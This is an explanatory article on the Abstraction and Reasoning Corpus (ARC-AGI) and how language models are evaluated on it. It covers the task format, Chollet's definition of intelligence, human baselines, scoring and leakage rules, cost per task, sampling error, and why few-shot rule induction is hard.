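# Language models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: generalising from few examples and measuring the results

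## What an ARC task asks and what the corpus was built to test

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, since renamed ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the deep learning library Keras, published it in 2019 as a test of general intelligence for people and machines. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, but for about five years no computer program did well on them. That included early large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best language models had passed 96% on the original puzzles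 and reached 84.6% on a harder second set. Whether such scores reflect an ability to learn from few examples depends on what the puzzles require and how much preparation the model had.

### One task, worked through

An ARC task is a puzzle with a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. A grid can be any rectangle from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. The data files store the colours as the digits 0 to 9, with 0 for black, and a language model usually receives these digits. Most tasks have two to five demonstration pairs and one or two test inputs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task and a median grid 9 cells high and 10 wide.

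Here is a very easy task, smaller than most real ones:

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test input

1 0 0      0 0 1        5 5 0      0 5 5        7 0 0      ? ? ?
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0        0 4 0  ->  0 4 0        7 8 0  ->  ? ? ?
3 0 0      0 0 3        0 0 6      6 0 0        0 0 9      ? ? ?
```

A solver who looks only at demonstration 1 might conclude that coloured cells in the left column move to the right column. That rule fits the pair perfectly. It also fits the top two rows of demonstration 2, but it fails on the bottom row, where a 6 travels from right to left. A left-right flip of the whole grid fits both pairs, and it gives this answer:

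```
0 0 7
0 8 7
9 0 0
```

The mistaken rule would have left the 9 where it was, getting seven of the nine cells right but scoring zero, because ARC counts only exact matches. The current rules allow two attempts per test input, while Chollet originally allowed three. The solver must also choose the height and width of the output. These never change in this example, but many tasks shrink, crop or enlarge the grid.

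Infinitely many odder rules also fit both demonstrations, such as "flip the grid unless it contains an 8", and no finite set of examples can exclude them all. The format works only because solvers share a sense of which rules are natural, and much of Chollet's design concerns what that sense may include.

### Why Chollet built it

Chollet objected that AI researchers measured progress by comparing machines with people on a fixed task such as chess, Go or a video game. In a person, skill at such a task is some evidence of a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference fails for machines, because their developers can produce skill in two other ways. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Or they can give the program more practice than any person could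 get. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when it was opened to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet illustrates the point with a table that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could "solve" any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its data. A system can therefore be highly skilled with almost no intelligence, so Chollet concludes that a test has to measure how a system acquires skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a learning system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not encountered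 before.

The paper gives a formal version in the language of algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, the formula comes to this:

> intelligence over a set of tasks ≈ average of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Each term is defined for reaching a fixed level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found once the system has the simplest program that fits its training examples. If that program already handles the new cases, the difficulty is close to zero and success earns almost no credit. Priors measure how much of the solution was built into the system, and experience measures how much it gained from data. Two systems with equal skill therefore get different scores if one needed far more practice.

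Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so ARC approximates the idea in its design. It limits experience by giving only a few demonstrations per task and making every task different. It is meant to test the developers as well as the system, since neither should have seen the evaluation tasks beforehand. Chollet had people write most of the tasks by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

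To control for priors, Chollet listed the ones he assumes. He took them from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the concepts that all children acquire very early. One is a grasp of objects, which includes knowing that cells that touch or share a colour belong together, that an object persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and that an object can affect whatever it touches. Another is goal-directedness, which lets a solver see a line in the output as if it were trying to reach a target and turning at obstacles. Solvers also need to count, compare, sort, and do simple addition or subtraction, with quantities up to about ten. Finally, they need basic geometry and topology, including lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a shape. The small task above needs only mirror symmetry. No ARC task requires language or facts about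 the world.

An ARC score does not fully match this definition. It is the percentage of tasks solved, and although the corpus fixes how many examples each task provides, the score does not account for how much data the solver was trained on beforehand. A system trained on a million similar puzzles and one trained on none can get the same score. Chollet also acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalisation each task required and no evidence that ARC scores predicted performance on anything else. He worried that the 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to permit shortcuts.

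Critics have questioned both Chollet's definition of intelligence and the benchmark. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. That seems right, though Chollet offered his definition as a useful target and did not claim it was exhaustive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more damaging possibility that the benchmark measures only aptitude at one class of abstraction puzzle. Only evidence from outside the corpus could settle that. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the benchmark, points out that ARC scores jumped in late 2024 just as language models learned to reason at length, and that those models went on to transform programming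 work. This is a single coincidence in timing, noticed by the benchmark's owners, but it is the kind of link to real-world usefulness that Chollet had hoped to find.

### The corpus and its successors

The 2019 corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. The 400 public training tasks are easier and introduce the format and the priors. Another 400 are public evaluation tasks, and the remaining 200 are hidden. Since mid-2024 the organisers have used 100 of the hidden tasks as a semi-private set for testing commercial models and kept the other 100 fully private for competitions.

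By then the corpus had visible faults, which *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes. Brute-force search could solve too many of the tasks. In the first public competition, in 2020, no single entry solved more than about 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of short programs. The same private tasks were also used in four competitions, and each of the roughly 10,000 scores that contestants received leaked a little information about them. The public evaluation tasks had turned out to be easier than the private ones, so a result on one set was a poor guide to the other.

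ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format. It has 1,000 public training tasks, some of them from the old corpus, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. The designers removed evaluation tasks that the 2020 programs had solved. They tested candidate tasks on members of the public and divided them so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the evaluation sets.

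The new tasks are difficult mostly because they combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Others place objects one after another, with each position depending on the last, so the solver must work through every step to find the final grid. Some make a rule conditional, for example stacking shapes on the left or the right according to the colour of an outline. Others define their own symbols, for example using a rectangle with a certain number of holes to give the colour for any shape with the same number of holes.

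ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player must discover by acting how each game works and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores a player by how many moves it needs compared with people.

### How well people do

ARC's organisers describe its tasks as easy for humans and hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-1, the early evidence that humans find them easy came from only two testers, and nothing suggests that they were typical. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that they scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them.

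LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, ran a much larger study. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five tasks at random from either the training set or the public evaluation set. Participants had three attempts per task and learned only whether each attempt was right. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. Within two attempts, the limit that now applies to machines, it was 72.6% and 60.2%. About a quarter of the people on the evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. Counting all their missing answers as failures would put that average at 55.9%, and counting them all as successes would put it at 68.9%. (Vahdati and colleagues give 77% as the average worker's score on the evaluation tasks, a figure that matches only the upper estimate for the easier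 training tasks.)

A third of the participants on the evaluation tasks solved everything they tried, and a sixth solved nothing. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 tasks, though only ten or twelve people tried each one. LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance, which depends on pay, motivation and who happens to sign up, from competence, meaning whether any person can in principle solve the task. Measured by competence, people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, although an ordinary online worker fails about a third of the evaluation tasks.

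*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports higher averages under easier conditions, using 75 training tasks whose output grid had the same size as the input. Forty people working under supervision solved 89.5% within three attempts, and 220 online workers solved 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The online figure leaves out people who solved ten tasks or fewer. Over a session of up to two hours, the online workers started answering sooner but became slightly less accurate. This fits Chollet's guess that practice would not make people better at ARC, though fatigue may have masked some learning. On one task, 54 people gave the correct grid at the first attempt, but more people gave one of three particular wrong grids. Many people seem to have found a coherent but wrong rule, like the column rule in the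 small example above.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers, Chollet and colleagues, did their own testing in person in San Diego. They had 407 people work through candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions, paying $115 to $150 plus $5 per task solved. Across all candidate tasks, participants solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted. The organisers kept a task for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it. On the tasks they kept, participants solved 66% of attempted test inputs, or 75% when averaged by task.

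The official leaderboard lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100% because at least two people solved every task, usually out of nine or ten who tried it. No single person need have come close to 100%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives an average of 60%, and ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* page gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks. Since the evaluation sets are supposed to match to within a percentage point, these numbers cannot all measure the same thing. The 53% is the least reliable, because its author divided an average read from a chart by a rough count of participants. The post also points out that people with 90 minutes and $5 per solution do best to abandon hard tasks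 quickly, so the averages may understate what they could do with patience. Selecting tasks that at least two people solved has the opposite effect and inflates the averages, because some very hard tasks will have qualified by luck.

A model that scores 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore above all of these estimates for the average person but below what ten people can manage between them. The same distinction applies to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game, but on one public game only 2 of 14 players did.

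Even the time people need is uncertain. The ARC Prize Foundation says that a task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. But its San Diego testers averaged 2.7 minutes on ARC-AGI-2, and the online workers in H-ARC spent over four minutes per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, including drawing the grid. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people, but it probably doesn't take them ten times as long.

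### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and test-time-adapted models

A zero-shot model receives the demonstration pairs and the test input in its prompt and answers without any change to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The "zero" means that it has had no training on ARC for the test; the prompt still contains worked examples. A model that writes out long reasoning before its answer is also zero-shot, although Chollet and colleagues count such reasoning as a form of adaptation.

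A fine-tuned model has had further training on ARC tasks, or on tasks made to resemble them, before the test. Its developers may use the public training tasks, altered copies of them, or hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial model has been trained this way. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. The Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, so a score that looks zero-shot may partly reflect earlier training on ARC data.

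A test-time-adapted model does work specific to each task during the test. One method is test-time training, which updates the model's weights separately for each task, using that task's demonstration pairs. Another is program search, where the model writes many candidate programs, software runs each one on the demonstration inputs, and only those that reproduce the known outputs are run on the test input. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task in this way. Teams often combine advance preparation with test-time adaptation. MindsAI, whose entry had the highest score in that year's competition, trained its model on public and synthetic tasks beforehand and then again on each private task as it came up.

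## How a model's output becomes a score

However it was prepared, a model answers an ARC task with a grid. Testers make several choices when they turn such grids into a published percentage, and not all testers make the same ones.

### One answer, step by step

ARC's task files use JSON, a plain-text format for data, and write each grid as a list of rows. The small mirror puzzle above has this test input and this correct output:

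```
Test input:      [[7,0,0],[7,8,0],[0,0,9]]
Correct output:  [[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,0,0]]
```

The testing software builds the prompt by copying the demonstration pairs and the test input from the file, leaving out the correct output, and adding a request for a grid. Writing a grid as text obscures its layout. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart in the prompt, although a person looking at the grid sees them touching.

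The organisers run their tests with open-source code. Its documentation, ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), lists the settings for each model, including a cap on the answer's length in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The example settings for OpenAI's GPT-4o allow 4,096 tokens, which is enough for the largest possible grid (1,861 characters in JSON) but not for the long reasoning that later models write before they answer. If a call to the model fails, the software can retry it within the same attempt, so a dropped connection does not by itself use up a guess.

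The model returns text, often with an explanation around the grid, so a program called a parser has to find the grid and convert it to rows of numbers. A parser that accepts only JSON lists would reject the same grid written as plain lines of digits. An answer the parser can't read scores zero, just like a wrong grid, though it is weaker evidence that the model missed the rule.

Finally, the software compares the two grids, which must match in height, width and every cell. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* also mentions pixel correctness, the percentage of cells that are right, which some teams use to track their progress. It makes a poor score because answers that ignore the rule can still do well. In the mirror puzzle, an entirely black grid gets five of the nine cells right, and in tasks that change only a few cells of a large grid, copying the input would get almost all of them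 right. Exact match gives no credit for such answers. It also makes lucky guesses very unlikely, since even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways. However, a solver who finds the rule but gets one cell out of 900 wrong scores the same as one who writes nonsense.

### Attempts and partial credit

Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input. The limit is now two, although ARC Prize's data page for ARC-AGI-2 gives two in one paragraph and three in a later one. The organisers allow more than one attempt because a few demonstrations can fit two reasonable interpretations, and some tasks are deliberately ambiguous in this way. The change matters a little, since the third attempt raised people's average by about four percentage points in the H-ARC study of online workers.

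A second attempt also helps a machine less than it helps a person. The H-ARC participants learned that their first answer was wrong before they tried again, whereas a contest entry submits both grids together and gets no feedback between them. If a tester sets a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero, the model will also tend to write the same answer twice. The limit applies only to submitted answers, though, so a system can try thousands of programs privately, as Greenblatt's did, before submitting at most two grids.

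Scoring rules differ for tasks with several test inputs. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test input, 29% had two, 3% had three, and a handful had four. On its data page, ARC Prize counts a task as solved only if the solver gets the output right for every test input. The contest rule, given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, is more lenient. It awards a point if either of the two predictions is exactly right and then averages "across all task test outputs". This could mean pooling all the test outputs in the set, or averaging within each task first and then across the tasks.

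The published scores show that each task is scored by the fraction of its test outputs that are correct, and that these fractions are averaged across tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That is 109.5 of 120 tasks, which is impossible under an all-or-nothing rule. It could mean half a point for a task with two test inputs, but also 146 correct out of 160 outputs pooled across tasks. The 2025 results rule out pooling. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the fourth and fifth entries 6.67% and 6.53%. Under pooling, two different scores must differ by at least one output, so a gap that small would require more than 650 outputs, but 120 tasks with at most four each have at most 480. Averaging within tasks fits both scores, which equal 8 tasks and 7⅚ tasks. An entry can get five-sixths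 of a task by solving one of two test inputs in one task and one of three in another.

A language model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which cannot be a whole number of tasks, because 101 out of 120 is 84.2% and 102 is 85.0%. So the organisers probably give partial credit when they test commercial models too.

The difference between the two rules is modest but not negligible. Suppose a system gets each test output right 85% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 85%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, using the shares above, it scores

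> 0.68 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.85² + 0.03 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.81

The true gap is probably smaller than these four points, because a system that has found a task's rule will usually get all of the task's outputs right.

The human baseline is similarly lenient. A candidate task passed human testing if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts, so there may be multi-part tasks that nobody fully solved in testing, even though the leaderboard lists humans at 100%.

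### What the evaluation sets protect against

Anyone can run a system on the public evaluation tasks and check someone else's result, but they can also train on the tasks or tune a system until it does well. ARC Prize asks developers not to read the tasks while building a system and not to use the score repeatedly as feedback, but it has no way to enforce this.

The semi-private tasks are not on the web, so a model cannot learn them from web data in training. But each time ARC Prize tests a commercial model, it has to send the tasks to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the data, and acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time. To look for leaks, the organisers compare each system's public and semi-private scores. Public tasks are easier to overfit, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private set has been exposed. This seems a weak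 check for ARC-AGI-2, because the organisers matched its sets for difficulty, so a model that has trained on neither set should show almost no gap.

The private tasks stay on the contest's machines. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs every entry without internet access, which excludes any system that calls a commercial model over the web. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the standings while the contest is open and the private set only for the final ranking. Teams must also publish their code before they see their private score. This setup prevents much of the leakage that weakened ARC-AGI-1.

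Kaggle calls its running standings the "public leaderboard", which is confusing because they are scored on the semi-private tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard. This is a stronger result than the same score on the public evaluation set would be, because the leaderboard tasks were hidden.

The same system can score less than half as much on one task set as on another. In 2024 the organisers ran several systems on both the public and the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the results. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 went from 21% to 14%, and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. These drops are partly because the public tasks were easier. But Greenblatt's program-writing system scored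 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, so no fixed adjustment converts a public score into a semi-private one.

### The verification policy

ARC Prize began verifying results because developers were announcing scores from different tasks and prompts. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the organisers run the model themselves on the semi-private set. The model receives each task and returns a grid, without tools or a software agent around it. The organisers exclude web search in particular because a query could leak a task. They test each configuration once and spend at most $10,000 on the run.

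Among commercial services, the organisers consider only those with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has to build a model that is good at more than one benchmark. Such companies do have that incentive, but they also have an incentive to advertise a high ARC score. The organisers' own finding that Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned the ARC colour code suggests that commercial success does not keep ARC data out of training.

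AI companies also donate to the Foundation. ARC Prize publishes the donations and gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks. A panel of outside academics reviews the testing policy, though not every result. ARC Prize releases models' individual answers on the public tasks, so outsiders can inspect them, but they have to trust the semi-private scores because publishing those answers would reveal the tasks.

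ARC Prize counts a task as wrong when a model fails to produce an output, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. If such tasks were left out of the score, a model that got 60 tasks right, got 40 wrong and returned nothing for 20 would score 60% instead of 50%, and a model could raise its score by returning nothing on hard tasks.

But the organisers don't apply the rule to every failed run. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned no output at the "high" reasoning setting, and ARC Prize left those runs off the leaderboard because too many answers were missing, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Under the current policy, the organisers may still omit a reasoning level if timeouts persist, but they commit to explaining each omission. A reader comparing models should therefore check for missing levels as well as low scores,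 because a model that often fails to answer may have no score where another model has a low one.

### Cost per task and the contest's limits

Since ARC-AGI-2, the organisers have published a cost beside every score. Chollet and colleagues argue that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC given unlimited resources, and that this would not be intelligence. They chose money as the measure of efficiency because it is the easiest to compare between people and machines. For a commercial model the calculation uses retail prices:

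> cost per task = (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price) ÷ number of tasks

The totals cover all test inputs and all attempts. The output tokens include the model's reasoning, which usually accounts for most of the cost. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. At $15 per million tokens, the output price in ARC Prize's example settings for GPT-4o, that reasoning would cost about $0.0014 and $2.07 respectively.

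The cost per task varies enormously. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The set has 100 tasks, so even the cheaper run would exceed today's $10,000 limit, and the more expensive one comes to about $2 million. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 per task. That is close to the 12.64% that the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored on the private set.

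Cost per task leaves out everything that happened before the test. The winning 2025 entry, from a team called NVARC, scored 24.03% at 20 cents per task, but that figure excludes the cost of first training the model on large amounts of synthetic data. Cost per task therefore does little to close the gap between an ARC score and Chollet's definition of intelligence. It also depends on retail prices, so the same model can appear more efficient just because its owner cuts the price.

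The Kaggle contest limits hardware and running time. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2 had four L4 graphics processors, which are modest data-centre chips, for twelve hours. A single run covers both the semi-private and the private tasks, 240 in total, so each task gets about three minutes using all four processors. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the compute budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task. Spread over 240 tasks, it would be 21 cents per task, which probably explains the 20 cents reported for NVARC.

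Under these limits, a contest score depends partly on how well a team compresses its model, as well as on how well the model reasons. To run an open model with 176 billion parameters on this hardware, Frieder removed some of its specialised sub-networks and stored others at three bits per number. The score therefore understates what the same method could achieve with more computing power.

### How much of a score is luck

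An evaluation set of 120 tasks is a sample of all the tasks that the designers might have written. If a system would solve a proportion *p* of that larger pool, its score on a random sample of *n* tasks will vary from sample to sample with a standard error of

> √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a system that scores 85% on 120 tasks, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. Scores commonly fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so an observed 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 92%. The standard error is largest, at 4.6 points, for a system that solves half the tasks. Partial credit lowers it slightly, because a task with two test inputs gives two pieces of evidence. If the outputs within a task were independent, the standard error at 85% would fall from 3.3 points to about 3.0.

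The error on the difference between two systems is even larger if they were scored on different test sets. Fields Model's 91.25% comes from the private set and Frieder's 87.22% from the semi-private one. The gap is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 4.0 points, so these scores alone are not enough to be confident that Fields Model is the better system.

A comparison of two systems is more precise when both attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks where their results differ affect it. Suppose system A solves five more tasks than system B out of 120, a lead of about four points. If their results differ on 15 tasks, A must have solved ten of those and B five. Two equally good systems would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. If their results differ on only five tasks, A must have solved all of them, and equally good systems would split that unevenly about 6% of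 the time. Leaderboards usually print only totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

Chance also affects whether a system meets the organisers' rules. ARC Prize accepts an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if its scores on the public and semi-private sets are within three points of each other. If both sets were random samples, an honest system with a true rate of 85% would fail this test about half the time. The real failure rate should be lower, because the organisers matched the sets for human difficulty, but three points is still a tight margin for sets this small. A system with a true rate of 82% would reach the contest's 85% prize threshold on more than one try in five. In a large contest with several strong entries, the winner's score is probably due partly to luck.

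Chollet and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5%, or six tasks, because a system can solve that many through crude heuristics or patterns that happen to fit. In May 2025 every model they listed scored below 5%, from Claude 3.7 at 0.9% to o3 at 3.0%, so the models' ranking meant very little.

This matters for claims about ability, which concern tasks that nobody has written yet, but not for deciding who won the contest, since the rules award the prize for results on the tasks actually set.

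### When two percentages are not comparable

The same model can get different scores depending on how much reasoning it uses and what software runs around it. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini scored 21% at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium, a difference far beyond sampling error. The released version of o3 scored 53% at medium, well below the preview's 76% and 88%. On ARC-AGI-2, adding a program that checks and revises its answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

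Scores can also come from different sets of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects mostly self-reported results and puts different sets in one table. Noemon's system is listed there with 92.5% on "ARC-AGI-2 Public Train", just above Fields Model's 91.25%. But the public training set includes many easy tasks and is meant for training. The label may also be wrong, since 92.5% is exactly 111 out of 120, and the public evaluation set has 120 tasks.

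A selection of high scores shows how much the figures conceal:

| Score | System | Tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | Noemon, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, labelled public training | self-reported |
| 91.25% | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | offline contest |
| 87.22% | Frieder | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | offline contest |
| 76% | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | about $200 per task |
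| 75% | Poetiq, with GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | self-reported |

The last two scores are almost equal, but they come from different benchmarks, and the released o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Testing 30 tasks instead of 120 saves money but doubles the standard error, to about nine percentage points for a system that solves half the tasks. Any rule for choosing the 30, such as taking only small grids, can also make the subset easier than the full set.

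Comparisons with human scores have the same problem. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported Poetiq's 75% as the first result above the average human score of 60%. Poetiq measured its score itself, on the public tasks, and the 60% is one of several conflicting estimates of human performance.

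## Why a small training set of varied tasks is hard to learn from, and what fine-tuning on more tasks adds

An ARC solver has about three examples from which to work out each task's rule, and its developer has a few hundred public tasks with which to prepare it. Several rules can fit so few examples, and so few tasks give a model little practice at finding rules. Developers cannot add examples to a hidden test task, but they can generate as many practice tasks as they like.

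### Several rules can fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a task shows two pairs in which a coloured cell moves along a row:

```
Demonstration 1    1 0 0 0 0  ->  0 1 0 0 0
Demonstration 2    0 0 1 0 0  ->  0 0 0 1 0
Test input         3 0 0 0 0  ->  ? ? ? ? ?
```

"Move the cell one step right" fits both pairs, and so does "move the cell right by the number of its colour". On the test input they disagree: the first gives `0 3 0 0 0` and the second gives `0 0 0 3 0`. Ten more demonstrations with colour 1 would not help, because the two rules agree on all of them. One demonstration with a 3 would:

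```
Demonstration 3    0 3 0 0 0  ->  0 0 0 0 3
```

This eliminates "move one step". It leaves both "move by the colour's number" and "colour 1 moves one step and any other colour goes to the right edge", which again give different outputs for the test input. The number of demonstrations therefore matters less than which rival rules they exclude. The two permitted attempts are enough to try two remaining rules but not three.

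Real tasks have the same problem. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes a task in which the answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no other. The first few examples may also fit "choose the thinnest line", and a solver that settles on that rule early will misread the remaining grids.

When several rules fit, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, makes this precise with the principle of minimum description length, which ranks rules by how well they compress the grids:

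> total length = length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained

The first term penalises needlessly elaborate rules, such as "flip the grid unless it contains an 8". The second penalises wrong rules, because the description has to list every cell that the rule gets wrong.

In the moving-cell task both rules reproduce the first two demonstrations, so only their length counts, and that depends on the language they are written in. One language might express a distance either as a digit from 0 to 9 or as one of four properties (the cell's colour, its row, its column or the width of the grid). Choosing among ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and choosing among four properties takes 2 bits, so "move by the colour's number" is the shorter rule. In a language that treats colours only as labels, the same rule needs a table with a distance for each colour, and "move one step"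 is much shorter. A person who sees blue and green cells would probably not think of the number rule, but a language model might, because it receives the colours as the digits 1 and 3.

A preference for short descriptions therefore works only as well as the vocabulary used to write them. Ferré's program could describe points, rectangles, and sums and differences of positions and sizes. With 30 seconds per task, it solved 29 of the 400 training tasks and 6 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. CompressARC, a later system by Liao and Gu, applies the same preference to a very small neural network. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description of the grids. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, with help from symmetries that Liao and Gu built into the network.

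When a system writes its rules as programs, we can measure how often a wrong rule fits every demonstration. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write up to thousands of Python programs per task and kept those that reproduced every demonstration. About 9% of the kept programs gave a wrong grid for the test input. Roughly half of these errors were on tasks where most of the kept programs gave the right grid, so a majority vote would have removed them. The 9% is an average over programs, so it gives most weight to easy tasks, where many programs pass, and probably understates the problem on hard ones.

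### Four hundred tasks are four hundred examples

Ordinary machine learning resolves ambiguity by using many examples. A network learning to tell cats from dogs gets thousands of photographs of each, so accidental patterns average out. The 400 original ARC training tasks contain about 1,300 demonstration pairs, but combining them does not have this effect, because a pair from a mirror task gives no information about how far a cell moves in another task. A model has to learn from the corpus how to find a rule, and each task is a single example of that.

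Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, attributes the difficulty of ARC for machine learning to the diversity of the tasks and the small number of examples in each. He distinguishes within-task generalisation, which is solving new examples of a rule the model has practised, from across-task generalisation, which is solving tasks with other rules. He considers across-task generalisation much more relevant, and it is what the evaluation sets measure.

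Other tests of learning from few examples are easier. Cole and Osman point to image benchmarks where each small task is to sort photographs into new categories. A model can learn once how to recognise objects in general and reuse that on every task, with hardly any further learning. They argue that such previously learned features can be harmful in ARC, because they bring in assumptions that the next task violates.

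The supply of tasks is also tiny by the standards of the field. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, observes that the original training set would fit on a floppy disk and that a standard image collection is about 100,000 times larger. ARC-AGI-2 added fewer new tasks than its total count. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, collected every public task with a known answer from both versions and found only 1,147 different tasks among 1,920 records, because 767 of the older tasks reappear in the newer training set.

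The program that won the 2020 contest, which scored about 20%, avoided the shortage of training tasks by not learning from them at all. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, wrote 142 operations by hand, each of which turns one grid into another. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how his program applied them repeatedly to the input grids, stored all the intermediate pieces, and looked for a combination that reproduced the demonstration outputs. Wind supplied the knowledge that a learning system would have needed to extract from 400 examples. According to Li and colleagues, he also looked at the public evaluation tasks while designing the program. He did not think the program brought general intelligence any closer.

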